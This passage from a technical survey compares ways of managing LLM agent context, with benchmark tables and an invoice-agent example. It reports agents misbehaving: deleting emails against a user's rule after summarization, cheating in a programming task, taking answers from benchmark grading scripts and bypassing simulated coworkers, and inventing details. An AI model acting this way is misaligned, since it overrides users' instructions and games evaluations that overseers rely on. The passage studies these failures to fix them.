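| Use sub-agents | 54.0 | 57.4 | 30.4 | 44.0 | 65.8 | 42.6 |

Every method raised both accuracy and the number of tool calls. Sub-agents worked best for Qwen3.5, while GLM-4.7 did better with summaries triggered by length. The ranking also changed with the benchmark. On BrowseComp-Plus, which uses a fixed collection of documents, GLM-4.7 did best when the harness kept only the results from the last three turns (80.2%, up from 65.6%).

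Xia and colleagues conclude that sub-agents suit models that are better at agentic work. GLM-5.0 fits this, scoring 60.0% on BrowseComp with sub-agents and 54.2% with recent results plus a summary. But the evidence is thin, because Qwen3.5 and GLM-4.7 differed by only 2.6 points across the three benchmarks in the plain loop. GLM-4.7's 5-point gap between summaries and sub-agents could also be due to chance, since its scores varied by about 4 points between repeats.

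Xia and colleagues attribute the gains to a shorter history keeping the agent searching when it would otherwise give up or offer a doubtful answer. With summaries at 32,000 tokens, the share of Qwen3.5's runs that ended this way fell from 53.4% to 2.4%, a drop of 51 points. Correct answers rose by 11.6 points, confident wrong answers by 1.4, and runs that hit a limit without answering by 38.

Changing when the harness summarized had a similar effect. When it waited until 64,000 tokens, Qwen3.5 averaged 41.7 tool calls instead of 57.7, and 20.2% of its runs ended inconclusively. Its accuracy was 45.0%, only 1.6 points lower than with the earlier trigger, so most of the extra searching improved accuracy very little.

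### Comparing repairs at equal cost

On BrowseComp, a Qwen3.5 run with sub-agents used 2.6 times as many tool calls as a plain run. The rise in score from 35.0% to 54.0% therefore combines the effects of a cleaner prompt and more tool calls. A builder can separate them by using the same total number of tool calls on repeated runs of the plain agent and comparing the scores.

Xia and colleagues did this with up to eight plain runs per question. They discarded runs in which the agent gave up or was unsure, then took the most common answer among the rest. With eight runs, Qwen3.5 scored 62.3% on BrowseComp, compared with 52.7% when no runs were discarded. They applied the same voting to up to four runs of each agent with a shortened history and compared the results by total tool calls.

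The best method for shortening the history beat the plain agent on BrowseComp and BrowseComp-Plus when both used the same number of tool calls. On xbench-DeepSearch, where fewer runs end inconclusively, the plain agent matched or beat that method. Comparing single runs would have hidden this. Sub-agents raised Qwen3.5's score on xbench-DeepSearch from 56.2% to 62.0%, but also raised its tool calls from 12.5 to 29.3, and a builder could have got a similar gain by running the plain agent more often.

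The same problem affects a headline result for SelfCompact, a harness by Li and colleagues that lets the model decide when to summarize. On one maths competition, it raised Qwen3.5-9B's score from 34.2% to 52.3%, but the model used about 93,000 tokens per question with SelfCompact and 16,000 without it. With summaries at fixed intervals and a nearly equal budget of 90,000 tokens, the model scored 44.9%. Letting the model choose when to summarize therefore accounts for about 7 of the 18 points gained.

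The number of tool calls is only a rough measure of cost, because a call late in a run that keeps its full history has a much longer prompt. The fairest comparison uses total cost, including the calls that write summaries and any sub-agents, and accounts for caching.

### Letting the model choose the moment

SelfCompact asks the model at regular intervals whether to summarize the history or continue. Under a short rubric, the model should summarize when it has resolved a subtask or is converging on an answer, and wait when it is in the middle of a derivation or stuck. It must quote evidence from the history for its decision. The question goes at the end of the prompt so the provider can reuse the cache, and the harness removes the question if the model decides to continue.

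Li and colleagues tested this on 150 questions from each of three search benchmarks. The table shows average accuracy and cost per question. The costs are slightly too low because every prompt token is priced as a cache read.

| Method | GLM-4.7-Flash | MiniMax-M2.5 | MiMo-V2-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove nothing | 36.6%, $0.13 | 54.6%, $0.19 | 48.9%, $0.25 |
| Delete all earlier turns | 38.2%, $0.03 | 57.5%, $0.04 | 52.1%, $0.09 |
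| Keep only the last three turns | 41.2%, $0.04 | 59.6%, $0.06 | 55.4%, $0.10 |
| Summarize at 30% of the window | 41.5%, $0.05 | 59.3%, $0.06 | 54.7%, $0.14 |
| SelfCompact | 46.4%, $0.07 | 63.9%, $0.08 | 59.2%, $0.13 |

This is better evidence than the maths result, because SelfCompact was more accurate and cheaper than removing nothing. It scored 4–5 points higher than fixed summaries, and its cost per question ranged from one cent less to two cents more. Keeping the last three turns did as well as fixed summaries, without a model call to write a summary.

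When GLM-4.7-Flash could summarize at any point but had no rubric, its average fell to 41.0%, no better than with fixed summaries. Some models used the summarization tool at unhelpful moments, and others hardly used it.

A badly timed summary can also turn a right answer into a wrong one. On a maths test with 12 summaries at fixed intervals, Qwen3-4B's answer went from wrong to right after a summary 1,486 times and from right to wrong 1,009 times. Some of these changes might have happened without a summary, since the model may give a different answer on each attempt. Skipping the summary whenever the current answer was right would have raised accuracy from 41.4% to 52.9%, but a real harness has no answer key to check against.

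### A summary that loses a rule

Suppose the invoice agent's harness summarizes the history after 12 reminders.

| In the history | In the summary |
|---|---|
| "Send a reminder for each of the 20 unpaid invoices." | Task: send reminders for 20 unpaid invoices |
| "Show me anything over €1,000 before you send it." | Nothing |
| Twelve reminders, with addresses and amounts | 12 of 20 sent |
| Invoice 2041, €1,200, customer C-88 | Next: invoice 2041, €1,200, customer C-88 |

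The agent now sends the €1,200 reminder without asking. Every fact in the summary is correct, the email goes to the right customer and no tool returns an error. The run would get full marks on a test that only counts sent reminders.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) produced this failure in *Lost in Context Compaction*. They asked a gpt-oss-120b agent to suggest emails to delete, but not to delete any until told. In 100 sessions, the agent never deleted anything before the harness summarized the history. The user then sent a neutral message such as "continue", and the agent deleted emails in 30 sessions, 28 of which had a summary that left out the rule. The agent deleted emails in 37% of the sessions where the summary lost the rule and in 8% of those where it kept it. Repeating the rule in the first message after the summary cut the number of sessions with deletions from 30 to 13.

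In a larger test, Wang and colleagues inserted rules into histories of about 100,000 tokens or more. The shortening methods they tested kept only 17% of the rules on average, though two methods that don't use a language model to write a summary lowered that average by keeping almost nothing. In two of the three settings, each history was made by joining separate conversations on similar topics. In the third, where the rules came from real GitHub issues and each history was a single coding run, the best method kept only 28.6%.

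Salle and colleagues found a much lower loss in 44 real coding sessions, where the next summary left out 19% of 269 user requirements. The summaries left out only 6.2% of requirements about what the software should do, but 35.9% of instructions about how to work and 36.8% of instructions about what to leave alone. An agent can often recover the requirements about the software from its own files, but those files don't show that the user wanted to approve each change.

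Losses can add up over several summaries. Salle and colleagues gave agents three rules against cheating in a programming task, such as a ban on using the internet. On average, the first summary left out 0.92 of the three rules and the tenth left out 1.93, although the models had explicit instructions to include constraints. Some of this rise may be due to which models wrote the later summaries, since Claude Opus 4.6 left out 0.51 rules per summary and GPT-5.3-Codex left out 2.73. The agents started cheating before the first summary, so the missing rules don't explain why they started.

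The fix is to store rules separately from the summary. Wang and colleagues had a small model read each user message and copy any rule into a list, which the harness added after every summary. The list kept over 90% of the rules. On questions with two possible answers, the share of answers that followed the rule rose from about 54% to 93–96%. If the user's messages are short, the harness can copy them all word for word.

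### Text the agent can restore

A list of rules doesn't help when the missing text is a fact that turns out to matter later. Any summary has to guess what the agent will need. Xu and colleagues derive a limit for the worst case. Suppose the history holds *N* independent blocks of *k* bits, the prompt has room for only *B* bits, and the agent must later reproduce one randomly chosen block exactly. Without a way to restore the text, its chance of success is at most

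*B*/(*Nk*) + 1/*k*.

With 100 long blocks and room for five, that is about 5%. Real histories are less random, so a good summary can do better, but not reliably. Tirmazi and colleagues gave Anthropic's compaction service a list of 15,000 items and explained that they would later ask only whether an item was on the list. The answers after compaction were little better than guesses. A Bloom filter, a standard data structure for this kind of question, made far fewer errors in the same space.

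VISTA, a system by Xu and colleagues, lets the agent archive any message or tool result and get the exact text back by reading a file. A dashboard in the prompt lists the size and age of each block and the space left. If the prompt exceeds its limit, the harness allows only tools that free space until the agent has made enough room. The table compares the accuracy, in per cent, of VISTA and other methods using Gemini 3 Flash on LOCA-bench.

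| Method | Accuracy | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|
| Remove nothing until the window is full | 22.7 | 3.51 million |
| Clear old results | 26.7 | 2.60 million |
| Summarize | 29.3 | 3.76 million |
| Archive automatically, with recovery | 44.0 | 2.73 million |
| Claude Code | 42.7 | 6.72 million |
| VISTA without the dashboard | 37.3 | 5.25 million |
| VISTA without recovery | 45.3 | 2.99 million |
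| VISTA | 50.7 | 2.86 million |

VISTA did much better than clearing or summaries, but it solved only five more of the 75 tasks than automatic archiving, which could be chance. The dashboard seems to matter because models are bad at judging how much space text takes up. Without it, their estimates of the total size were typically off by 43–84%, and the agent archived text 255 times and restored it 57 times. With the dashboard, it archived text 69 times and restored it 105 times.

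VISTA also scored 58.0% on BrowseComp-Plus and Claude Code 52.0%, but Xu and colleagues had set the context window to 12,000 tokens so that early evidence would often drop out. Claude Code did about as well as VISTA on GAIA, where runs are short. It cost only slightly more than VISTA on LOCA-bench ($1.05 per task compared with $0.93), because 92.9% of Claude Code's input came from the cache.

Su and colleagues also designed ReFold to protect the cache. With every tool call, the agent writes one line about what it is doing and lists recent steps whose results it no longer needs. The harness folds those steps into a note and replaces repeated output, such as a file the agent has read twice, with a pointer to the first copy. It makes these changes only once every three steps. If the agent requests a folded step, the harness appends the original text to the prompt, so the prefix stays the same.

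In the traced run, 87% of the prompt came from the cache, compared with 51% when the harness made changes at every step. On 250 coding and terminal tasks with each of two Qwen3.6 models, ReFold cut tokens by 18–60% and cost by 2–45%, depending on the model and benchmark. The agents solved the task in 223 of the 500 model-task pairs with ReFold and 216 without it, so there is no sign that ReFold made them solve fewer tasks.

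Letting an agent restore removed text helps only if the agent uses the option well. When Salle and colleagues saved the full history to a file before each summary, the results didn't improve, and GPT-5.3-Codex's score on the research papers fell from 0.38 to about 0.24. An agent that has lost a rule has no reason to look for it, so the separate list is necessary even when the full history is on disk.

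### Choosing by what the agent still needs

If the prompt fits in the window and removing old text in a replay doesn't improve the next call, the harness can keep the full history. Otherwise, how to shorten it depends on what the agent will need from the old text.

| What the agent still needs | What the harness should do |
|---|---|
| Nothing, or text that a tool can fetch again | Clear old results in batches |
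| The conclusions, but not the exact text | Summarize after a finished subtask and copy the user's rules in full |
| Exact text, but nobody knows which part | Fold it and leave a handle |
| Only the answer to a self-contained subtask | Use a sub-agent |
| The current state, at every step | Keep it in the prompt, or have a program repeat it |

The last row covers tasks like Mittal's, where agents declined faster when the harness kept only a carried-over state and recent turns.

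Fetching text again is safe only if the source hasn't changed. The invoice agent can look up a customer's address a second time with little extra work. But if it clears the list of unpaid invoices and searches again after some customers have paid, its count of 12 out of 20 no longer matches the new list.

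## Keeping intermediate results out of the prompt

A harness can keep most data out of the prompt from the start, as well as shortening the prompt later through clearing, summaries and folding. In programmatic tool calling, the model writes a program that calls the tools, processes their results and returns only a short answer. In a persistent runtime, results stay in the memory of a running program, and the model refers to them by name. In latent compression, a tool result enters the prompt as a small set of learned vectors instead of words.

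### Calling tools from code

Anthropic promoted programmatic tool calling in two posts in November 2025. In the earlier one, which Willison (2025) commented on in *Code execution with MCP* on 4 November, Anthropic describes an agent that has to attach a meeting transcript to a customer record. In the ordinary loop, the model reads the transcript as a tool result and then copies it in full into the next call. For a two-hour meeting, this could add 50,000 tokens, and the model may make copying mistakes. In a program, one line stores the transcript in a variable and the next passes it to the second tool.

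Anthropic's *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform* announced the feature in the company's API. The developer marks the tools that code may call, and the API turns their definitions into Python functions. The model writes a script, which runs in a sandbox, an environment isolated from other systems. When the script reaches a tool call, it pauses while the harness runs the tool and returns the result to the script. Only the script's final output enters the prompt.

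Keeping intermediate results out of the prompt cut average token use on complex research tasks by 37%, from 43,588 to 27,297. Accuracy on an internal test of knowledge retrieval rose from 25.6% to 28.5%, but the post doesn't give the number of tasks, so a gain that small could be due to chance. Anthropic's *编程式工具调用*, the Chinese version of its current documentation, reports an average gain of 11% on search benchmarks such as BrowseComp, with 24% fewer input tokens.

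Commercial products now include the technique. Anthropic's web search and web fetch tools can filter results with code before they reach the prompt. OpenAI offers a version in which the model writes JavaScript. It advises developers to name the stages of a workflow that should use a program, because a general instruction to use programs efficiently doesn't specify where to switch to one. Anthropic says some models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, can't use the feature.

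### Adding up 20 pages of invoices

Suppose the firm wants to know how much its customers owe on overdue invoices. The `find_invoices` tool lists 1,000 invoices in 20 pages of 50, and each page takes 2,000 tokens. The rest of the prompt takes 20,000 tokens, and each tool call takes 100.

In the ordinary loop, the model requests page 1, reads it, requests page 2, and so on. By the last call, the prompt contains all 1,000 invoices, and the model has to pick out the overdue ones and add up the amounts. In programmatic tool calling, it could write this instead:

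```python
read = count = owed = 0
while True:
    page = find_invoices(offset=read)
    for inv in page["invoices"]:
        if inv["status"] == "unpaid" and inv["due"] < "2026-12-05":
            count += 1
            owed += inv["amount"]
    read += len(page["invoices"])
    if read >= page["total"] or not page["invoices"]:
        break
print(read, page["total"], count, owed)
```

The program outputs the number of invoices it read, the number that exist, the number overdue and the sum owed. The table uses an assumed total of 350 tokens for the program and its output. The costs are based on the Claude Opus 5.5 prices given earlier and exclude output tokens and any charge for running the code.

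| Method | Model calls | Input tokens | Cost without caching | Cost with caching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One page per turn | 21 | 861,000 | $3.44 | $0.47 |
| Page 1, then the other 19 pages at once | 3 | 104,100 | $0.42 | $0.32 |
| Page 1, then a program | 3 | 64,550 | $0.26 | $0.12 |
| A program straight away | 2 | 40,350 | $0.16 | $0.11 |

Most of the token saving comes from making fewer model calls, which doesn't require code. If the model requests the last 19 pages together, it avoids 88% of the input tokens, but all 40,000 tokens of invoices still enter the prompt.

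The model also has to add up the invoices itself. If it handles each invoice correctly 99.9% of the time, it has only a 37% chance of handling all 1,000 correctly. A program does the arithmetic reliably, and its total is correct as long as its rule for picking invoices is right.

In the third row, the model looks at one page to learn the field names before it writes the program. Anthropic recommends describing a tool's output format in its definition, which can make this extra call unnecessary.

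### LOCA-bench's comparison of remedies

Zeng and colleagues compared programmatic tool calling with five other remedies on LOCA-bench, in environments of 128,000 tokens. One of the five shows the model how much context space is left after each tool call, and another lets it save notes in files. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed.

| Method | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
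|---|---|---|---|
| Plain ReAct loop | 10.7 | 21.3 | 38.7 |
| Clear old tool results | 12.0 | 24.0 | 40.0 |
| Clear old reasoning | 12.0 | 28.0 | 37.3 |
| Compaction | 13.3 | 24.0 | 36.0 |
| Report the space left | 4.0 | 33.3 | 41.3 |
| Notes in files | 8.0 | 30.7 | 44.0 |
| Programmatic tool calling | 24.0 | 30.7 | 49.3 |

Each score covers 75 tasks, so GPT-5.2's gain from programmatic calling is eight tasks, which alone could be due to chance. Across the three models, however, the agents completed 78 of 225 tasks with programmatic calling and 53 without it, a difference much less likely to be due to chance. Their runs also got shorter, with GPT-5.2's average falling from 141,000 tokens to 102,000.

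The comparison is less informative about clearing and compaction. For Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.2, the harness started to remove text only at 200,000 tokens, but their plain runs averaged 101,000 and 141,000, so in many runs it may never have removed anything. GPT-5.2 dropped from 38.7% to 36.0% with compaction, a difference of only two tasks. DeepSeek-V3.2 had a lower threshold of 100,000 tokens. Compaction let its runs grow to an average of 1.48 million tokens, but the model completed only two more tasks.

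Zeng and colleagues suggest that programmatic calling succeeds because it keeps long intermediate results out of the prompt and makes the agent's exploration more systematic. In one task, the agent had to find all the low-stock products in a web shop. It looked up a single product to learn the format, then wrote a loop that fetched every page, so it couldn't mistake the first page for the whole catalogue.

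The gain came from letting programs call the other tools directly. The model could already run code, because 14 of the 15 basic tasks included a Python tool and the other included a terminal. But it had to retype data from tool results into its programs, which is how the vibration reading of 1.61 became 2.46.

The harness can make a large difference even when the model stays the same. Claude Opus 4.5 completed 34.0% of tasks in the plain loop, 40.0% with Zeng and colleagues' version of programmatic calling and 49.3% with Anthropic's. Anthropic hasn't published the details of its version, but the researchers think it is probably closer to what Claude learned in training.

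The same model completed only 26.7% of the tasks in the Claude Agent SDK, a full harness with compaction and sub-agents. Zeng and colleagues found that the model often used these features badly. On tasks about a course website, it launched many sub-agents to collect quiz and assignment details but didn't give them the tools they needed. It then had to do the work itself with much of its context already used up, and it invented some of the details. The plain loop completed only five or six more tasks, so this is better evidence of how sub-agents can fail than of how often they do.

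### Smaller gains on office work

Programmatic calling helped much less in a study of newer models. *Is Bash All You Need?* (Mak, Suresh and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of giving tools to Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. The tasks came from TheAgentCompany, which simulates work at a software firm, and APEX-Agents, which covers banking, consulting and law. The table gives the average score, with partial credit, and the total tokens per task.

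| Interface | TheAgentCompany, Opus 4.8 | TheAgentCompany, GPT-5.5 | APEX-Agents, Opus 4.8 | APEX-Agents, GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct tool calls | 44.9%, 945,000 | 45.3%, 465,000 | 41.1%, 397,000 | 39.8%, 328,000 |
| Programmatic tool calls | 52.9%, 406,000 | 45.1%, 242,000 | 40.1%, 337,000 | 37.8%, 256,000 |
| A command shell only | 69.4%, 264,000 | 67.1%, 377,000 | 48.5%, 215,000 | 44.6%, 176,000 |

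Programs cut tokens by 15–57%, but clearly raised the score only for Opus 4.8 on TheAgentCompany. One likely reason is that there was less data to keep out of the prompt than on LOCA-bench. With direct calls, all the tool calls and results in a typical task came to 16,000–20,000 tokens, whereas GPT-5.2 received about 111,000 tokens of tool results per task on LOCA-bench. The programs typically combined only two tool calls, and on TheAgentCompany 65% of them reported success, compared with 93% of direct calls.

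A shell can also keep intermediate results out of the prompt, because one command can pass its output straight to the next or save it in a file. Willison likewise finds command-line tools more effective than MCP for coding agents. But the shell's advantage in this study may come partly from the fact that the 60 tools Mak and colleagues built for TheAgentCompany didn't cover everything the shell could do with the same services.

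Some models also have trouble writing tool calls as code. *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* (Patel, Sen and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 309 tasks from BFCL. Each tool simply returned the arguments it was given, so the test measured whether a model could write the right calls, not whether a shorter prompt helped it. Eleven of 14 models did at least as well with code as with JSON. The other three, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4-mini, scored 20–27 points lower with code because they wrote the characters `\n` where the script needed real line breaks.

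Code used fewer tokens than JSON only when a task needed more than about 26 calls at once, because the instructions for writing programs use tokens too. Code was also more reliable for very large batches. Claude Sonnet 5 could request up to 70 calls at once in JSON without leaving any out, but at 100 calls it never produced the complete set in JSON and always did in code. This model can therefore reliably request 19 invoice pages together in JSON, but it should use a loop in code to request 100.

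### Results that stay in memory

When a program ends, its variables normally disappear. Ran, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *CaveAgent*, built an agent in January around a Python session that stays open for the whole run. At turn *t*, the model writes code *c*ₜ, which changes the state of the session from *S*ₜ₋₁ to

*S*ₜ = Exec(*c*ₜ, *S*ₜ₋₁).

The data stays in *S*, and the model sees only what the code prints. The harness first places tools and data in the session and lists their names, types and descriptions in the prompt. If the code prints too much, the model gets an error message with a suggestion to print a summary.

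Suppose the firm next asks how much of the overdue total is more than 60 days late. If the invoice program had saved the overdue invoices in a variable called `overdue`, the model could answer with one more line of code and no tool calls. The harness could also save `overdue` as a spreadsheet, so the model doesn't have to write out every row. But the variable won't reflect payments that arrive later, and a summary of the history has to include its name or the model may have no record of it. Anthropic's code execution tool now keeps Python variables in a similar way across requests that use the same container.

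Ran and colleagues tested six models three times each on the retail and airline parts of τ²-bench. Average success was higher with CaveAgent than with ordinary tool calls in 11 of the 12 comparisons. The largest gains were on retail tasks, where Qwen3-Coder rose from 41.2% to 54.7% and Kimi K2 from 60.8% to 71.3%. Several of the airline gains were within the normal variation between runs. The models with CaveAgent both wrote code and had persistent variables, so the test doesn't separate the effects of the two.

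A set of 30 tasks on stock-market data separates the two effects better. The table gives the success rate and total tokens for each group of tasks. The agent in the middle column also had a persistent Python session, but its harness could only move data into the session and results out of it as text.

| Task | CaveAgent | Code with text only | Ordinary tool calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding data | 100%, 123,000 | 80%, 250,000 | 80%, 295,000 |
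| Analysis | 100%, 116,000 | 100%, 119,000 | 10%, 1,337,000 |
| Charts | 90%, 405,000 | 40%, 1,001,000 | 30%, 663,000 |

The ability to run code accounts for nearly the whole gain in analysis, while most of the gain in charts came from letting the harness take the finished data directly from the session. The success rates are all multiples of 10%, which suggests ten tasks per group. A difference between nine and four successes could be chance, but a difference between ten and one almost certainly isn't.

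An agent can also store intermediate results in files instead of variables. In another test, Ran and colleagues gave DeepSeek-V3.2 a shell and told it to save its data in files. It used 1.73 million tokens, compared with 504,000 for CaveAgent. This seems to contradict the office study, in which the shell had low token counts.

The instructions explain most of the difference. When Gemini 3 Pro did the finance tasks with a shell, 137,000 of its 184,000 prompt tokens were instructions repeated at every call, mainly on how to save and load files. The remaining 47,000 tokens were fewer than CaveAgent's 67,000. With shorter instructions, files might use no more tokens than variables. Each figure comes from a single run, so the exact ratios mean little.

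Storing data exactly doesn't guarantee that it's correct, because the model can still write the wrong update. In two simulated scenarios with 40 turns each, DeepSeek-V3.2 kept every variable correct, but Qwen3-Coder passed only 81% of the checks.

### Tool results as vectors

Before a language model processes a prompt, it turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. It can also accept vectors that don't correspond to any word. In November, Liu and colleagues, who measured how tool results fill a search agent's prompt, used this to replace each search result with 128 vectors. A smaller model reads the task, the agent's latest reasoning and the full result, and a trained adapter converts its output into vectors the agent can use.

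The argument for vectors is that they can hold more information than words. A token from a vocabulary of 150,000 can carry at most about 17 bits (log₂ 150,000). A vector with 1,000 usable numbers could carry 1,000 bits even if each number had only two distinguishable values. This is an upper limit, and a real model may be able to use far less.

During training, the agent itself stays the same. It predicts its next action twice, once from the full text and once from the vectors, and the training adjusts the compressor so that the two predictions agree. The quantity to minimize is

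*L* = *λ*₁ *D*(*p*_full ‖ *p*_latent) + *λ*₂ CE(*y*, *p*_latent).

The first term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the prediction from the vectors differs from the prediction from the text. The second penalizes the compressor when the agent gives a low probability to *y*, the action it took in a recorded run. The weights *λ*₁ and *λ*₂ balance the two terms. The compressor therefore learns to produce vectors that preserve what affects the next action, not the wording of the result.

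Liu and colleagues tested two agents on four sets of factual questions. The table gives the percentage of exactly correct answers when the agent received search results as full text, a written summary or vectors.

| Test | Qwen3.5, text | Summary | Vectors | GLM-4.7-Flash, text | Summary | Vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 23.7 | 24.7 | 24.8 | 21.5 | 16.0 | 23.5 |
| TriviaQA | 56.1 | 54.7 | 59.2 | 41.5 | 46.0 | 51.5 |
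| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 17.3 | 21.1 | 24.0 | 26.5 | 22.5 | 28.0 |
| HotpotQA | 11.0 | 23.1 | 25.7 | 20.5 | 13.5 | 23.5 |

Replacing full text with vectors cut the agent's token use by 70–89% and running time by 24–56%. Running time is the fairer measure, because the smaller model still has to process every result in full. On HotpotQA, a written summary gave Qwen3.5 most of the same gain, so much of the benefit there probably came from the shorter prompt. The scores for GLM-4.7-Flash are all multiples of half a point, which suggests 200 questions per test. If so, its gains outside TriviaQA are only three to six questions per test.

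On Natural Questions, increasing the number of vectors from eight to 128 raised a score that gives partial credit from 26.3% to 31.5%. The compressor also works better when its input shows what the agent is looking for. When it received only the search result, without the task or the agent's reasoning, the share of exact answers fell from 23.5% to 18.3%.

The method requires training a compressor for the particular agent and access to the agent's internals, so it doesn't work with a model that accepts only text through an API. The test answers were also short facts, so the results don't show whether 128 vectors could preserve every amount on a page of invoices, which is necessary for an exact total.

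### Sandboxes and unseen errors

Code written by a model needs a secure place to run, with resource limits and monitoring. Anthropic notes that direct tool calls avoid this overhead. While preparing their tests, Mak and colleagues found that some agents with a shell took answers from the benchmark's public grading scripts, and others read the files behind the simulated coworkers instead of contacting them. The researchers blocked access to the scripts and encrypted the files. They recommend a shell only where the builder can isolate it, and programs that can use only approved tools where security rules require a fixed list.

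Approved tools can still do damage when a program calls them in a loop. The program could send 20 wrong reminders before the first result reaches the model, and rerunning it after a crash could send some reminders twice. Anthropic suggests allowing code to call tools that are safe to repeat. For the invoice agent, those are `find_invoices` and `get_customer`. `send_email` can remain a direct call so that the harness can check each message before it goes out.

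A bug in a program can affect every record without producing an error message. Suppose 30 of the 1,000 invoices have the status "part-paid", but none of them is on page 1. The program shown earlier counts only invoices marked "unpaid", so it skips all 30 and prints a plausible total that is too low. A model that read every page might have noticed the third status, or a comment such as "disputed, do not contact", which the program never reads.

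To catch the missing status, the program could stop with an error when it finds a status it doesn't recognize, and print the number of invoices with each status. It could also print a few unusual records, such as the invoice with the largest amount and any invoice without a due date, so that the model might spot other problems. This output would take perhaps 200 tokens, compared with 40,000 for the full list. The builder can also test the program on an earlier month whose correct total the firm already knows.

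Builders sometimes want to keep data hidden from the model. Anthropic describes a harness that replaces customers' names, email addresses and phone numbers with placeholders and restores the real values when another tool needs them. The details can then move from a spreadsheet to a customer database without entering the prompt. But the model can't detect that an address looks wrong, so a program has to check it.

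Errors in vectors are harder to find because a person can't read the vectors to check whether they still contain a due date or an amount. A harness that uses vectors should keep the original text of every tool result in its log. If a run fails, the builder can replay the faulty call with the text in place of the vectors to check whether the compression lost something the agent needed.
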